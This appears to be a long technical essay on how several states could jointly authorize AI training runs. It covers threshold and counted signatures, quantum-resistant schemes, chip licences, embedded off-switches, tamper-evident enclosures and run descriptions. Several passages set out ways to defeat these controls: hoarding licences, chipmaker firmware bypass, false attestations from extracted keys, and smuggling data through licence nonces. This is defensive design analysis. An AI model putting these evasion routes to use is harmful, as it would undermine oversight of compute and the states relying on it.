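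*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007), first presented in 1999, identified a subtler flaw in Pedersen's protocol, which lets a few dishonest participants influence the key it produces. The flaw affects versions that exclude a cheat and continue. Participants reveal their contributions to the public key before they have settled whose contributions will count, so two conspirators can calculate the key with and without one of their own contributions. If they prefer the key without it, one accuses the other of sending a bad share and gets that contribution excluded. This in effect lets them choose between two random keys, so if they want a key whose last bit is 0, they succeed three times in four instead of one time in two.

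In the repaired protocol, the participants first share their secret numbers using a different type of check value, from Pedersen's *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, that reveals nothing about the numbers even to a computer with unlimited power. They deal with all complaints and fix the list of valid contributions before any participant reveals its part of the public key. A participant who then refuses to reveal its part gains nothing, because the others hold enough shares to reconstruct the missing contribution and include it.

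Gennaro and colleagues also proved that the bias is harmless in some uses. For example, threshold Schnorr signatures, in which several holders sign jointly, remain secure with Pedersen's simpler protocol. States would probably still want the repaired version, so that diplomats would not have to explain why a rival's influence on the key does not matter. It requires some extra messages, but this is a trivial burden for something states would do once in several years. Newer protocols protect against stronger attackers. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* describes a protocol that takes three rounds of messages with an honest majority and stays secure even if the attacker decides whom to corrupt while it is running, as an intelligence service would.

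### The assembled key

These methods let nine states create a key that none of them knows and check that every share is valid. However, reconstructing the key to use it puts the whole key in one place. Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert magnetic cards containing their shares into a machine, which reconstructs the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir pointed out that the machine holds no secret between uses, so the company need not protect it against inspection.

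Rival states could take advantage of that by building the machine together, examining every part, running it in a shielded room and crushing it afterwards. But inspection would have to rule out every hidden memory and transmitter, and a single engineer could undo the work of all the others. Pedersen's protocol does not remove the problem either. It creates the shared key without a trusted party, but Pedersen concedes that deciphering a message with that key still requires one.

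At the rate Belfield expected, states would have to assemble the key to the world's AI chips five to twenty times a year. A state that copied it even once could approve its own runs in secret. A company that discovers a forged cheque can get a new key from its bank, but that state would have no reason to let anyone discover the copy. Dealing new shares of the same key would not help, because the copy would still work.

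## Signing together without assembling the key

States can avoid that risk by never assembling the key, even to use it. In a threshold signature, each of m holders computes part of the signature from its own key share, and the parts add up to one signature that a chip can check like any other. Schnorr signatures suit this method because their last step, s = r + c × x, uses only multiplication and addition. The private key x is a weighted sum of the key shares. If the random number r is the sum of numbers that the states picked separately, each state can compute its part of s and publish it without giving away its share.

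### The two rounds of FROST

The best-known protocol of this kind is FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it in detail but is not an internet standard. A coordinator passes messages between the signers and adds up their results. The coordinator holds no secrets, and outsiders may read the messages, provided that the recipients can tell who sent each one.

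In round one, each participating state picks two random single-use numbers (nonces), d and e. It keeps both secret and publishes g^d and g^e.

In round two, the coordinator sends every participant the message and the full list of published pairs. Each state then:

1. hashes the message, the public key, the list and a participant's number to get that participant's binding factor b, and repeats this for everyone on the list;
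2. computes g^d × (g^e)^b for each participant and multiplies the results together to get R;
3. hashes R, the public key and the message to get c, as in an ordinary Schnorr signature;
4. computes its signature share, d + e × b + c × w × k, where k is its key share and w its weight from Lagrange interpolation.

The coordinator adds up the signature shares to get s, and the pair R and s is the signature.

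The three-of-five example from the previous section shows the arithmetic. The private key is 13, the public key is 30, and states 1, 3 and 5 hold the shares 8, 10 and 11, with weights of 4, 3 and 11. The base is 8. Its powers are reduced to their remainders after division by 103, and all other results to their remainders after division by 17. Suppose the hash c is 4 and the binding factors are those in the table.

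| State | w × k | d and e | Published pair | b | Signature share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32, leaves 15 | 3 and 5 | 100 and 14 | 2 | 3 + 5 × 2 + 4 × 15 = 73, leaves 5 |
| 3 | 30, leaves 13 | 6 and 2 | 9 and 64 | 7 | 6 + 2 × 7 + 4 × 13 = 72, leaves 4 |
| 5 | 121, leaves 2 | 1 and 4 | 8 and 79 | 6 | 1 + 4 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 33, leaves 16 |

The published pairs and binding factors give R = 72. The signature shares add up to 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17, so s = 8. The chip calculates 8^8 and 72 × 30^4, and both leave a remainder of 61 when divided by 103. It therefore accepts the signature, although no state or machine has ever calculated the private key, 13.

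### Cheating and carelessness

Earlier threshold versions of Schnorr signatures used only one nonce per signer. A dishonest participant who joined many signing sessions at once could combine the honest signers' answers into a valid signature on a message those signers had never seen. The binding factor prevents this by tying each answer to one message and one list of participants, so answers from different sessions cannot be combined. Under a five-of-nine rule, four dishonest states and a dishonest coordinator still cannot forge a signature, as long as the states created their key shares securely and nobody can reverse the one-way calculation behind the public key.

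Stopping a signature is much easier. If one of the five participants sends a wrong signature share, the total is wrong and the chip rejects it. The coordinator can find the culprit by testing each share against the published numbers. In the example, state 5's share of 16 should give 13, because 8^16 leaves a remainder of 13, whereas a false share of 15 would give 66. The coordinator can then start again without state 5. A participant who sends nothing is harder to deal with, because the protocol cannot distinguish a refusal from a power cut, and the group would have to agree on a deadline. Connolly and colleagues mention ROAST, an additional protocol that makes FROST work despite such disruption. Even without ROAST, if the coordinator drops one saboteur after each failure, four saboteurs can spoil at most four attempts before the five honest states sign together. That delay is bearable for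 a decision that states would make five to twenty times a year.

A state that answers three requests with the same two nonces exposes its key share, because the other participants then have three equations with three unknowns (d, e and the key share) and can solve them. Each state must therefore delete its nonces after one use, but restoring a signing computer from an old backup could bring back deleted nonces without anyone noticing. Ordinary signers using Ed25519, a common relative of Schnorr's scheme, avoid the danger by calculating the nonce from the key and the message. FROST signers must not do that, because another participant could rerun the session with a different contribution and collect several answers with the same nonces.

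FROST also does not ensure that a state knows what it is approving. The coordinator supplies the message, so each state must check that it matches the run its officials reviewed.

### Letting the chip count

The alternative is for every state to have its own key and for the chip to count valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take this approach to approving new rules for the guarantee processor. Their pseudocode, which would work equally well for a run authorization, goes as follows:

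1. Hash the document with SHA-256.
2. Take the next signature and look up its signer in the chip's list. Skip it if the signer is not there, or if the chip has already counted that signer.
3. Check the signature against the signer's public key, and count the signer if it is valid.
4. Accept the document as soon as the count reaches m. Reject it if the signatures run out first.

Without the check for duplicates, one state could submit its signature five times. For the same reason, the list must not contain the same public key under two names.

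Counting separate signatures requires no joint ceremony, because each state creates its own key pair on equipment it trusts and publishes the public key. A shared key requires the distributed key generation described in the previous section, which needs private channels between rival states, a common public record and usually an honest majority. FROST also needs two exchanges of messages for every signature. With separate signatures, a state can sign when it likes on an offline computer and send the result by courier.

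Outsiders can also inspect the counting rule. An engineer who examines the chip finds nine public keys and a requirement for five signatures. With a shared key, the engineer finds one public key, which looks the same whether nine states hold shares of the private key or one state has all of it. States that did not attend the ceremony would have to trust the participants' account of who holds the private key.

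Counted signatures show who approved a run, whereas a FROST signature shows only that enough holders did. Some governments might prefer a FROST signature, since a small state could approve a run without publicly defying an ally. But the other signers would still know that it had taken part, because the list they receive in round two identifies every participant.

The states could keep the signature shares as a private record of who took part, but any five of the nine could fake that record. Five shares determine the whole curve, including the other four shares, so five conspirators could make it appear that an innocent state had signed. If the states instead counted separate signatures, five conspirators could still approve the run, but they could not forge another state's approval. That seems a serious advantage if the states later have to establish who let a dangerous run go ahead.

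A shared key makes it easier to change the membership. The current holders can issue shares of the same private key to a new group, and the chips need no update because the public key stays the same. However, five former members who secretly kept their old shares could still produce a signature that the chips would accept. If the chips instead count separate signatures, every chip needs a new list of signers. Petrie and Aarne would let a signed update change the list or the number of signatures required, but a chip that never received the update would still accept the former members' signatures.

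Counting signatures takes slightly more space. An Ed25519 public key is 32 bytes and a signature is 64, so a five-of-nine rule means storing 288 bytes of keys instead of 32, and sending 320 bytes of signatures instead of 64. A guarantee processor could easily handle this. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) leaves less room, because it proposes putting thousands of checking circuits in each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Storing eight extra keys would add about 2,000 bits of permanent memory to each circuit, making it perhaps 5% larger. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area, so the increase is probably acceptable.

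Approving training runs therefore doesn't require threshold cryptography if designers can still change the chip. Counting signatures gives the same m-of-n rule with a simpler setup and a better record. It also makes complicated rules easier to implement. For example, Petrie and Aarne suggest that updates to the whole system might need a supermajority, while small changes to a parameter might need fewer signatures. With a shared key, each of those rules would need its own key and set of shares.

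Shared keys remain useful where the checking hardware has room for only one public key. Many chips already use a single public key to check their maker's signature on firmware. In the next batch, the maker could install a public key that the states had created together, without redesigning the check if the algorithm stayed the same. This would not help with chips already in use, because the maker knows the private key that matches their public key.

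A state could also combine the methods by splitting its own private key among several of its agencies, while the chip stores nine public keys, one for each state. The chip would verify each state's signature in the ordinary way, but a spy in one ministry could not sign for the country. Counting signatures cannot replace splitting a key when the task is decryption, because a file cannot be decrypted without the key, however many people consent.

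### Chips that outlive their algorithms

Both methods fail if someone breaks the signature algorithm. The best-known threat is a large quantum computer, which could reverse the one-way calculation behind Schnorr and other elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker could use one to work out the private key from the public key in any chip. Splitting the private key among nine states would not help, because the attacker would not need their shares. Connolly and colleagues state that FROST does not protect against quantum attack, and Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures, partly because progress in AI could speed up quantum computing.

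Approvals that chips have already used are not at risk. A spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them in twenty years, but a forged approval is useful only while some chip will still accept it, so the working life of the chips determines the deadline. Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer begins work on adding such controls to its chips, the new chips will take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If work began in late 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034, and the chips would then stay in use for several more years.

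The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards companies follow far beyond the United States, plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035 (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). A chip that can check only elliptic-curve signatures could easily still be running then.

Replacements already exist for counted signatures. Moody, Alagic and colleagues at NIST list standards that include ML-DSA, which relies on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and several schemes that rely only on hash functions. These replacements take up more space. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a public key is 1,312 bytes and a signature is 2,420 bytes, so five signatures total about 12 kilobytes. The chip could store a 32-byte hash of each public key and receive the full keys along with the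 signatures.

Hash-based signatures seem particularly well suited to run approvals. The states would be signing a hash anyway, so a scheme that depends only on the hash function adds almost no new way to fail. Some of these schemes can produce only a limited number of signatures, and signing twice with the same one-time key lets others forge signatures. That makes them awkward for a busy website, but at twenty approvals a year, a key that can produce 1,024 signatures would last more than fifty years.

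### Quantum-resistant threshold signatures

Splitting a quantum-resistant key among several holders is harder. In a Schnorr signature, the shares add up. In ML-DSA, the numbers in a signature must be small, and the signer discards any attempt that is too large or would reveal something about the key, then tries again. But ordinary key shares multiplied by their interpolation weights are not small, and the holders must decide together whether to discard an attempt without showing one another its contents. Hash-based schemes are difficult to split because they contain almost no algebra that would let holders add their parts together.

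In a call by Brandão and Peralta published in January 2026, NIST asked cryptographers for threshold versions of standard algorithms and for new algorithms that are easier to share. Each full submission must include a specification, open-source code, measurements and notes on patents. The security requirements fit a group of rival states fairly well. Submitters must prove that their scheme withstands participants who actively cheat, argue that it withstands an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running, and discuss how holders could recover after a break-in.

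By mid-October 2026, teams had presented 60 previews of planned submissions, and NIST lists at least one threshold version of each main type of signature.

| Algorithm | Status in 2026 | Threshold versions previewed |
|---|---|---|
| Schnorr signatures, including Ed25519 | Ed25519 is a standard, but vulnerable to quantum computers | FROST, Gargos and others |
| ML-DSA | Standard | Mithril, Quorus, TALUS |
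| Hash-based signatures | Several standards | Haystack, TALH |
| FALCON, based on lattices | Standard in preparation in January | ATMACA |
| UOV, based on systems of quadratic equations | Candidate | Vinaigrette, DUOV |
| HAWK, based on lattices | Withdrawn in July | Kettle |

Mithril, for example, uses secret sharing with short shares to limit size, according to the title of its preview talk in PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*. The Mithril and TALUS teams both told NIST that patents may apply, which could complicate an international scheme.

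None of these is ready to put in a treaty. In January, Brandao (*Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, 2026) expected full submissions in October, but the last preview talks took place only on 13 October, and NIST had not yet confirmed a new deadline. Public analysis and a report will follow the submissions. The report may recommend further steps but will not create a standard. States that insisted on a shared, quantum-resistant key would probably have to wait years for a scheme that experts had examined thoroughly.

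Chip designers do not have to wait for a sound threshold version of ML-DSA. The call requires a threshold version of a standard signature to pass the ordinary check for that signature, so a designer could build in the ML-DSA check now and use it to count separate signatures. If a threshold version later proved sound, the states could create a shared key and replace the list of nine public keys with one, provided the chip allowed the change.

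### The attack on HAWK

New algorithms carry their own risk, because attacks on them may be found even after long review. HAWK was a candidate for an additional US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, it was one of nine candidates to advance to the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). On 28 July the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly helped manage the project.

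The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but nobody had found a usable one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key in HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but they would have to double in size to be as strong as people had thought, and compactness was one of HAWK's main attractions. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal.

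The attack does not affect ML-DSA or the other candidates, so it is not a reason to distrust quantum-resistant signatures in general, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Public review exists to find such flaws in time, and Anthropic points out that SIKE, an earlier candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. The worry for AI chips is that attacks can emerge faster than hardware can change. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new features to all the leading AI chips takes one to four years. A manufacturer that had chosen HAWK in May and built it permanently into its chips would have learned of the weakness in July, and could not have corrected any chip it had already made. A threshold version of HAWK would have had the same flaw, because an attacker who recovers the whole key does not need the shares.

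### Planning for replacement

A chip that accepts new software could switch to another signature algorithm, but it would need a signed instruction. If the chip can only check signatures made with the broken algorithm, an attacker can forge that instruction too. The replacement algorithm therefore has to be in the chip before the original is broken.

Petrie proposes giving different circuits on the same chip different algorithms, several of them quantum-resistant. An attacker has to get past most of the circuits to use the chip, so breaking one algorithm would not be enough. A run authorization could apply the same principle by requiring two signatures from each state, such as one using an elliptic curve and one using ML-DSA. Pairing an elliptic curve with HAWK would have remained at least as secure as using the elliptic curve alone. But each state would have to protect two private keys and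 could not sign if it lost either.

Petrie would also include some circuits that use no cryptography. Each would hold 10,000 secret bits, and every monthly licence would have to contain 50 of them, picked at random by the circuit. After five years an eavesdropper would know about half the bits and would have to guess the other 25 or so in each request. With a delay of one second per guess, guessing them would take about a year. This is a clever backup for a single regulator but less attractive for rival states, because whoever loaded the secret bits at the factory could also issue licences. Public keys avoid this problem because the chip holds nothing secret.

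Counting separate signatures also protects against a broken algorithm, because the states need not all use the same one. If nine states used three algorithms, three states each, someone who broke one algorithm could forge only three of the five required signatures. Using several algorithms would also suit governments that prefer their own national standards, although the chip would have to support every one.

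It is less clear whether anyone should be able to replace the public keys. Petrie would fix them permanently in the circuit, because memory written after manufacture could end up with the wrong keys, by accident or on purpose. Petrie and Aarne would let a signed update change them. If an update needed five of nine signatures, five states could remove the other four from the list. If it needed seven, any three states could keep a broken algorithm in service, and one of them might already be exploiting the flaw.

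## Tying an authorization to chips and to a period of time

Requiring signatures from governments does not prevent an unapproved training run if the chips work without checking for them. Courts can punish the owner afterwards, but to prevent the run, designers have to make chips that work only with a valid approval, and each approval has to expire. Engineers have developed this idea furthest for operating licences, but a run authorization would need most of the same mechanisms.

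### One licence from request to expiry

The embedded off-switch that Petrie designed has a licence cycle that is easy to follow. It takes place in a security block, a small circuit that controls some essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data. If five of nine states had to sign, the cycle would go like this:

1. The chip powers on. The block's usage allowance, which counts how much more work it will permit, starts at zero, so its part of the chip does nothing.
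2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, its nonce.
3. The owner collects the nonce and sends it to the states.
4. Five states decide that the owner may use the chip, and each signs a licence for that nonce.
5. The owner loads the licence into the chip. The block checks the signatures and the nonce, then raises its allowance by a set amount.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block stops its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

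The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day, the states would issue 3.65 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would then be about one in 10^26.

By the same figures, each signing state would have to produce two billion signatures a day. No official could review them all, and the private key would have to be kept on a computer that answers requests around the clock instead of in a vault. A standard construction called a Merkle tree would reduce this load. Each state would sign one hash covering all the day's requests, and each block would check a chain of about 30 hashes to confirm that its nonce was among them. This would make the blocks somewhat larger. Petrie leaves approval by several parties to future work.

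The allowance also measures work rather than time, so an idle chip keeps its allowance, and a licence meant for one day could still be valid a month later. A licence that expires on a date needs a clock that the owner cannot reset and that keeps running when the power is off.

### Firmware, enclosure or thousands of switches

The quickest way to add the check is through the firmware of existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version of offline licensing, in which the chip does not need a permanent connection to the regulator. The licence is a small signed file containing a device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip accepts it only if the device number matches its own and the licence number is higher than any it has used before. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion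 cycles per second would use up in just under a week.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that any such system needs a licence, a meter and a way to throttle the chip. It cites Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock functions in Intel's processors, as a commercial precedent. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the security features a firmware-based version needs, including a check on the maker's signature and protection against loading older firmware.

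Memory may limit how often the chip can accept a licence. The safest place to record used licences is a set of tiny fuses that nobody can restore once they have blown. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days.

A more serious weakness for rival states is that the chipmaker signs the firmware that contains their public keys. The maker could sign a newer version with different keys or no licence check, and the chip would accept it. A government could order the maker to do so, much as the FBI tried to make Apple sign special software in 2016. One company could therefore bypass all the states, however many had to approve a licence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favours periodic authorization as a supplement to export controls, but presents firmware features as a way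 to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security.

The guarantee processor does the check instead of the chipmaker's firmware. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can inspect the data going in and out as well as a licence. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open, so that engineers from any state can compare it with scans of randomly chosen processors. They also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority's decision. Rival states could each supply one, although a manufacturer might then find it easier to sabotage the chip.

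The processor and the AI chip share a sealed enclosure. In one design, a fine mesh of conductors runs through the walls, and sensors detect the change in its electrical properties when someone cuts or drills it. The enclosure can then erase the secret keys inside or destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging a capacitor through it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Security companies have made such enclosures for small cryptographic devices for decades, but an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure must let that heat out without giving tools a way in. Putting a whole rack in one enclosure is simpler, but a single breach then exposes every chip inside, and technicians cannot replace a broken part without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard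 to estimate.

Embedded off-switches rely on many security blocks spread across the chip rather than on a physical barrier around it. About 0.5% of an H100 could hold 10,000 of these blocks. An attacker who disables one gains almost nothing, because the others still stop their parts of the chip. The attacker has to alter thousands of circuits without damaging the working parts next to them, and then start again on the next chip. If all the blocks share a design, however, one logical flaw could let an attacker bypass them all, so Petrie recommends using several independent designs.

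| | Firmware check | Guarantee processor | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Existing software on the chip | Separate processor sealed in with the chip | Thousands of circuits throughout the chip |
| What it can check | Signatures and amount of use | Signatures, amount of use and rules about the work | Signatures and amount of use |
| What an attacker must defeat | One check per chip | One enclosure, which may hold many chips | Most of the circuits in every chip |
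| Who could secretly weaken it | The chipmaker, at any time | Whoever makes or installs the parts | Whoever designs or makes the chip |

Ansari favours existing performance counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. That division seems right for approving training runs, because a security block in Petrie's basic design cannot distinguish one computation from another. A chip could still combine the two hardware designs, and it would then keep its off-switches even if someone removed the enclosure.

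### Licences for one chip and for every chip

A device-specific licence works on only one chip. If inspectors find that 500 chips have disappeared from a data centre, the signers can stop renewing the licences for those chips and keep renewing the rest. They can also shut down the chips of a single company or country. The weekly signatures in Buterin's *d/acc*, which work on every industrial AI chip, are meant to rule out such selective treatment, including exemptions for favoured users.

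The signature itself does rule it out, because anyone can copy a public signature to any chip. The proposed proof of publication on a blockchain is less reliable, because a chip cannot read the blockchain directly. It would have to check a proof supplied by its owner, and that check would depend on the honesty of the people who maintain the blockchain.

Exemptions could still arise from the way chips measure time. A single signature that covers every device cannot contain a nonce from each one, so the chip needs another way to recognise a fresh signature. Suppose the signatures carry week numbers, and the chip follows the rule in Petrie's firmware design, accepting any number higher than the last it used. An army could buy 100,000 chips and leave them unused for a year while the signers published 52 weekly signatures. If the signers then stopped, the army could load the saved signatures one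 after another and run its chips for a year. Buterin wants a pause of one or two years, so the saved signatures could last for half of it or more. A clock that the owner cannot reset would solve the problem, since the chip could then reject signatures from past weeks.

A government could also have chips made without the trusted component, or with its own public key, so that they run without the weekly signatures. Buterin suggests random inspections, but the military sites that worry him most are the ones governments are least likely to open to foreign inspectors.

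Signatures valid for every device make it hard to grant an exemption during a crisis, but they don't prevent someone from preparing one years ahead by secretly making unlocked chips. They are still useful because a secret line of chips would need help from designers and factory staff, and very few factories can make the most advanced chips.

The disadvantage is that the same public signature also keeps stolen and smuggled chips running. States could combine the two types by requiring a weekly signature for all chips and a longer licence for each one. They could then stop a single stolen chip or every chip, but could not exempt a favoured chip from a general halt. Approving a single training run requires device-specific signatures, because a general signature would work on any cluster in the world.

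### How long a licence should last

Short licences let states act quickly, but long ones are easier for operators to manage. Petrie and Aarne use the example of a three-month licence, which would let an owner ignore a new rule for up to three months. The average delay would be about six weeks if the rule were equally likely to come at any point in the term. In three months, 100,000 H100s could finish three runs of 10^26 FLOP. With a weekly licence, they could complete at most a quarter of one such run before the licence expired.

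But a weekly licence means 52 renewals a year instead of four, any of which could fail. Petrie suggests that licences should last at least several days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or carry the licences in on a storage device. Power cuts are also a problem, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip that loses power loses the rest of its allowance. After a blackout, a data centre with 100,000 security-block chips could not resume work until the states had answered a new request from each one.

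Renewal is hardest at sites that operators have cut off from the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne propose data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, so that licences can enter but nothing can leave. This works for the numbered licences of the firmware design but not for security blocks that use nonces, because each chip with such a block must first send out about 10 kilobytes. For 100,000 chips, that is a gigabyte of random numbers at every renewal, which a spy could replace with encrypted data because the two look the same. Smuggling out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take 1,000 renewals, but passwords or source code would fit easily into one.

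A variant from Petrie replaces the random number with the block's identity number combined with a count of the licences it has used. About 2,000 bits of permanent memory are enough for daily licences over five years. The states can predict the next number, so nothing has to leave the site. But the states can also issue licences in advance, and an owner can save them up by leaving chips idle. To prevent hoarding, designers must either let messages out of the site or build in a trusted clock.

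Petrie and colleagues would let the authorities shorten or lengthen the interval between licence updates as circumstances change. Lengthening it is easy, since the next licence can last longer. Shortening it takes effect only as existing licences run out, so states that wait for a crisis before changing from quarterly to weekly licences may wait three months for the change. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a design in which the authorities sign a licence with a compute budget and a time window, and the device counts its own use offline and enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed. This maximum could keep the states from issuing a dangerously long licence.

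An expired licence can slow a chip down instead of shutting it off. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which the chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost eight years on 100,000 H100s but only 290 days on a million, so a fallback that is harmless in a small cluster could still be useful to the largest developers. Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting cluster size instead, so that only small groups of chips can work without a licence.

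Weekly licences seem reasonable for ordinary data centres, which can renew them automatically. For isolated sites, monthly licences might be a better compromise, provided that the chips have reliable clocks. However, 100,000 H100s need about a month for one run of 10^26 FLOP, so even a monthly licence would give the owner time to finish a run that the states wanted to stop.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

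Processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia already have security features that might seem suitable for enforcing such a scheme. Their trusted execution environments are protected areas that keep a customer's data secret from the company running the machine. They also produce attestations, which are signed statements about the chip and its software.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, broke this protection using physical access to the machine and a device that observes the traffic between its processor and memory. They built the device from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. On an Intel server with all its security updates, they extracted a key that let them sign false attestations. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running the work without protection, by presenting another computer's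 report as their own. AMD's latest server processors were also vulnerable.

The attack is possible because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which reveals patterns to anyone who can watch the traffic. The encryption is part of the hardware, and Intel has said an update cannot change it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces another attack from 2025, Battering RAM, to the same weakness and considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware repairs.

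Intel and AMD do not intend their products to withstand such attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, explains that the system relies on whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Trusting the host is sensible for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company. Under multi-state authorization, however, the security features have to restrain the machine's owner, which may be a government with its own laboratories.

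The attack would not let anyone forge a licence, because the chip needs only public keys to check one. An attacker would have to bypass the check or the mechanism that stops the chip. Embedded off-switches make this difficult because they multiply the work needed on each chip. False attestations are much easier to scale, since someone with one extracted key can make false claims about many machines. This is a serious problem for firmware licensing, because regulators would use attestations to confirm that owners had installed the new firmware and were not hoarding licences. It is a worse problem for any scheme that relies on chips to report what they are computing.

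One response is to prove who looks after a machine. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for the identity number of each processor it manages, and customers check the certificate along with the usual attestation. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests. Intel has proposed a similar system called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Both help a customer who trusts the organisation but fears an impostor. But if a government certified that its chips were in its own guarded building, that would do little to reassure a rival state. A certificate from international inspectors who had sealed the machines themselves would be more credible.

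Ansari argues that the hardware should reveal tampering, as in inspections of nuclear material, but need not be unbreakable. Seals and cameras only have to make it hard to tamper with thousands of chips unnoticed. This works against a government that wants to cheat in secret, but not against one that expels the inspectors and openly breaks the seals, because it may have the computing power it wanted by the time the others respond. For that case, Petrie and Aarne say the enclosure has to destroy the chip before anyone can get past the controls.

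Designers have to include much of this from the start. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tells buyers to ask for tamper protection and attestation while a chip is still in development, because the maker must add them before the design goes to the factory.

### What exists and how long the rest would take

Chips already on sale have several of the necessary parts, including firmware signature checks, device identities and, in Intel's case, paid licences for extra functions. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell systems encrypt the fast links between AI chips and let a remote user verify the whole system through attestation. These Nvidia features protect the customer's data but do not stop the chips when a licence expires.

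The rest is mostly still at the design stage. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that monitors a chip's power use, but the complete guarantee processor, its enclosure and the embedded off-switches are still designs. Ansari places tamper-resistant counters for a chip's operations at the same early stage.

Firmware would be the fastest route. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment, including to chips already sold, up to a year. This would need the chipmaker's full cooperation. The software should be fairly simple, probably simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

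A tamper-evident enclosure for existing servers might take one to three years to develop. Petrie and Aarne think a separate organisation could develop both the enclosure and a guarantee processor built into a replacement network card for $10 million to $100 million. That is at most about a week's rent for 100,000 H100s at the price used earlier, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Data centre operators would still have to agree to install the cards, and rival states would have to trust the people who made them.

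Controls inside the AI chip would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of five and a half to eight years from the start of development to sufficiently wide use, which is close to the upper part of Petrie and Aarne's range. Until then, older chips would continue to run with limited guarantees or none, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out.

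## Tying an authorization to one training run and its size

An operating licence allows a chip to run but does not restrict what it computes. A developer with licences for 100,000 H100s could use the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a model that no state has reviewed. To enforce a run authorization, the guarantee processor sealed in with each chip would also have to compare the chip's work with the document the states signed.

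### An example run description

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, list the details that AI companies should log about each research workload: its owner, the type of chip, the time window, the code and datasets, and any other workloads or AI agents that it starts. Most of these belong in a run description too, along with a FLOP budget. For a run slightly larger than 10^26 FLOP, part of the description might look like this:

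| Field | Example entry | What a device could check |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 2027-014 | That it has not accepted this number before |
| Chips | Hash of a list of 100,000 chip identities | That its own identity is on the list |
| Dates | 1 March to 15 April 2027 | The date, if the owner cannot reset its clock |
| FLOP budget | 1.2 × 10^26 | The number of operations so far |
| Starting weights | Random, from seed 48213 | That the same seed produces the same weights |
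| Code | Hash of the training program | That the program it loads has this hash |
| Data | Hash of 17 trillion tokens | That each batch comes from this dataset |
| Purpose and expected abilities | General assistant, with a safety case attached | Nothing |

The full document could be hundreds of pages long, because the states sign only its hash. If the developer arranges the chip identities in a Merkle tree, each chip needs only its own entry and a chain of 17 hashes, which total 544 bytes.

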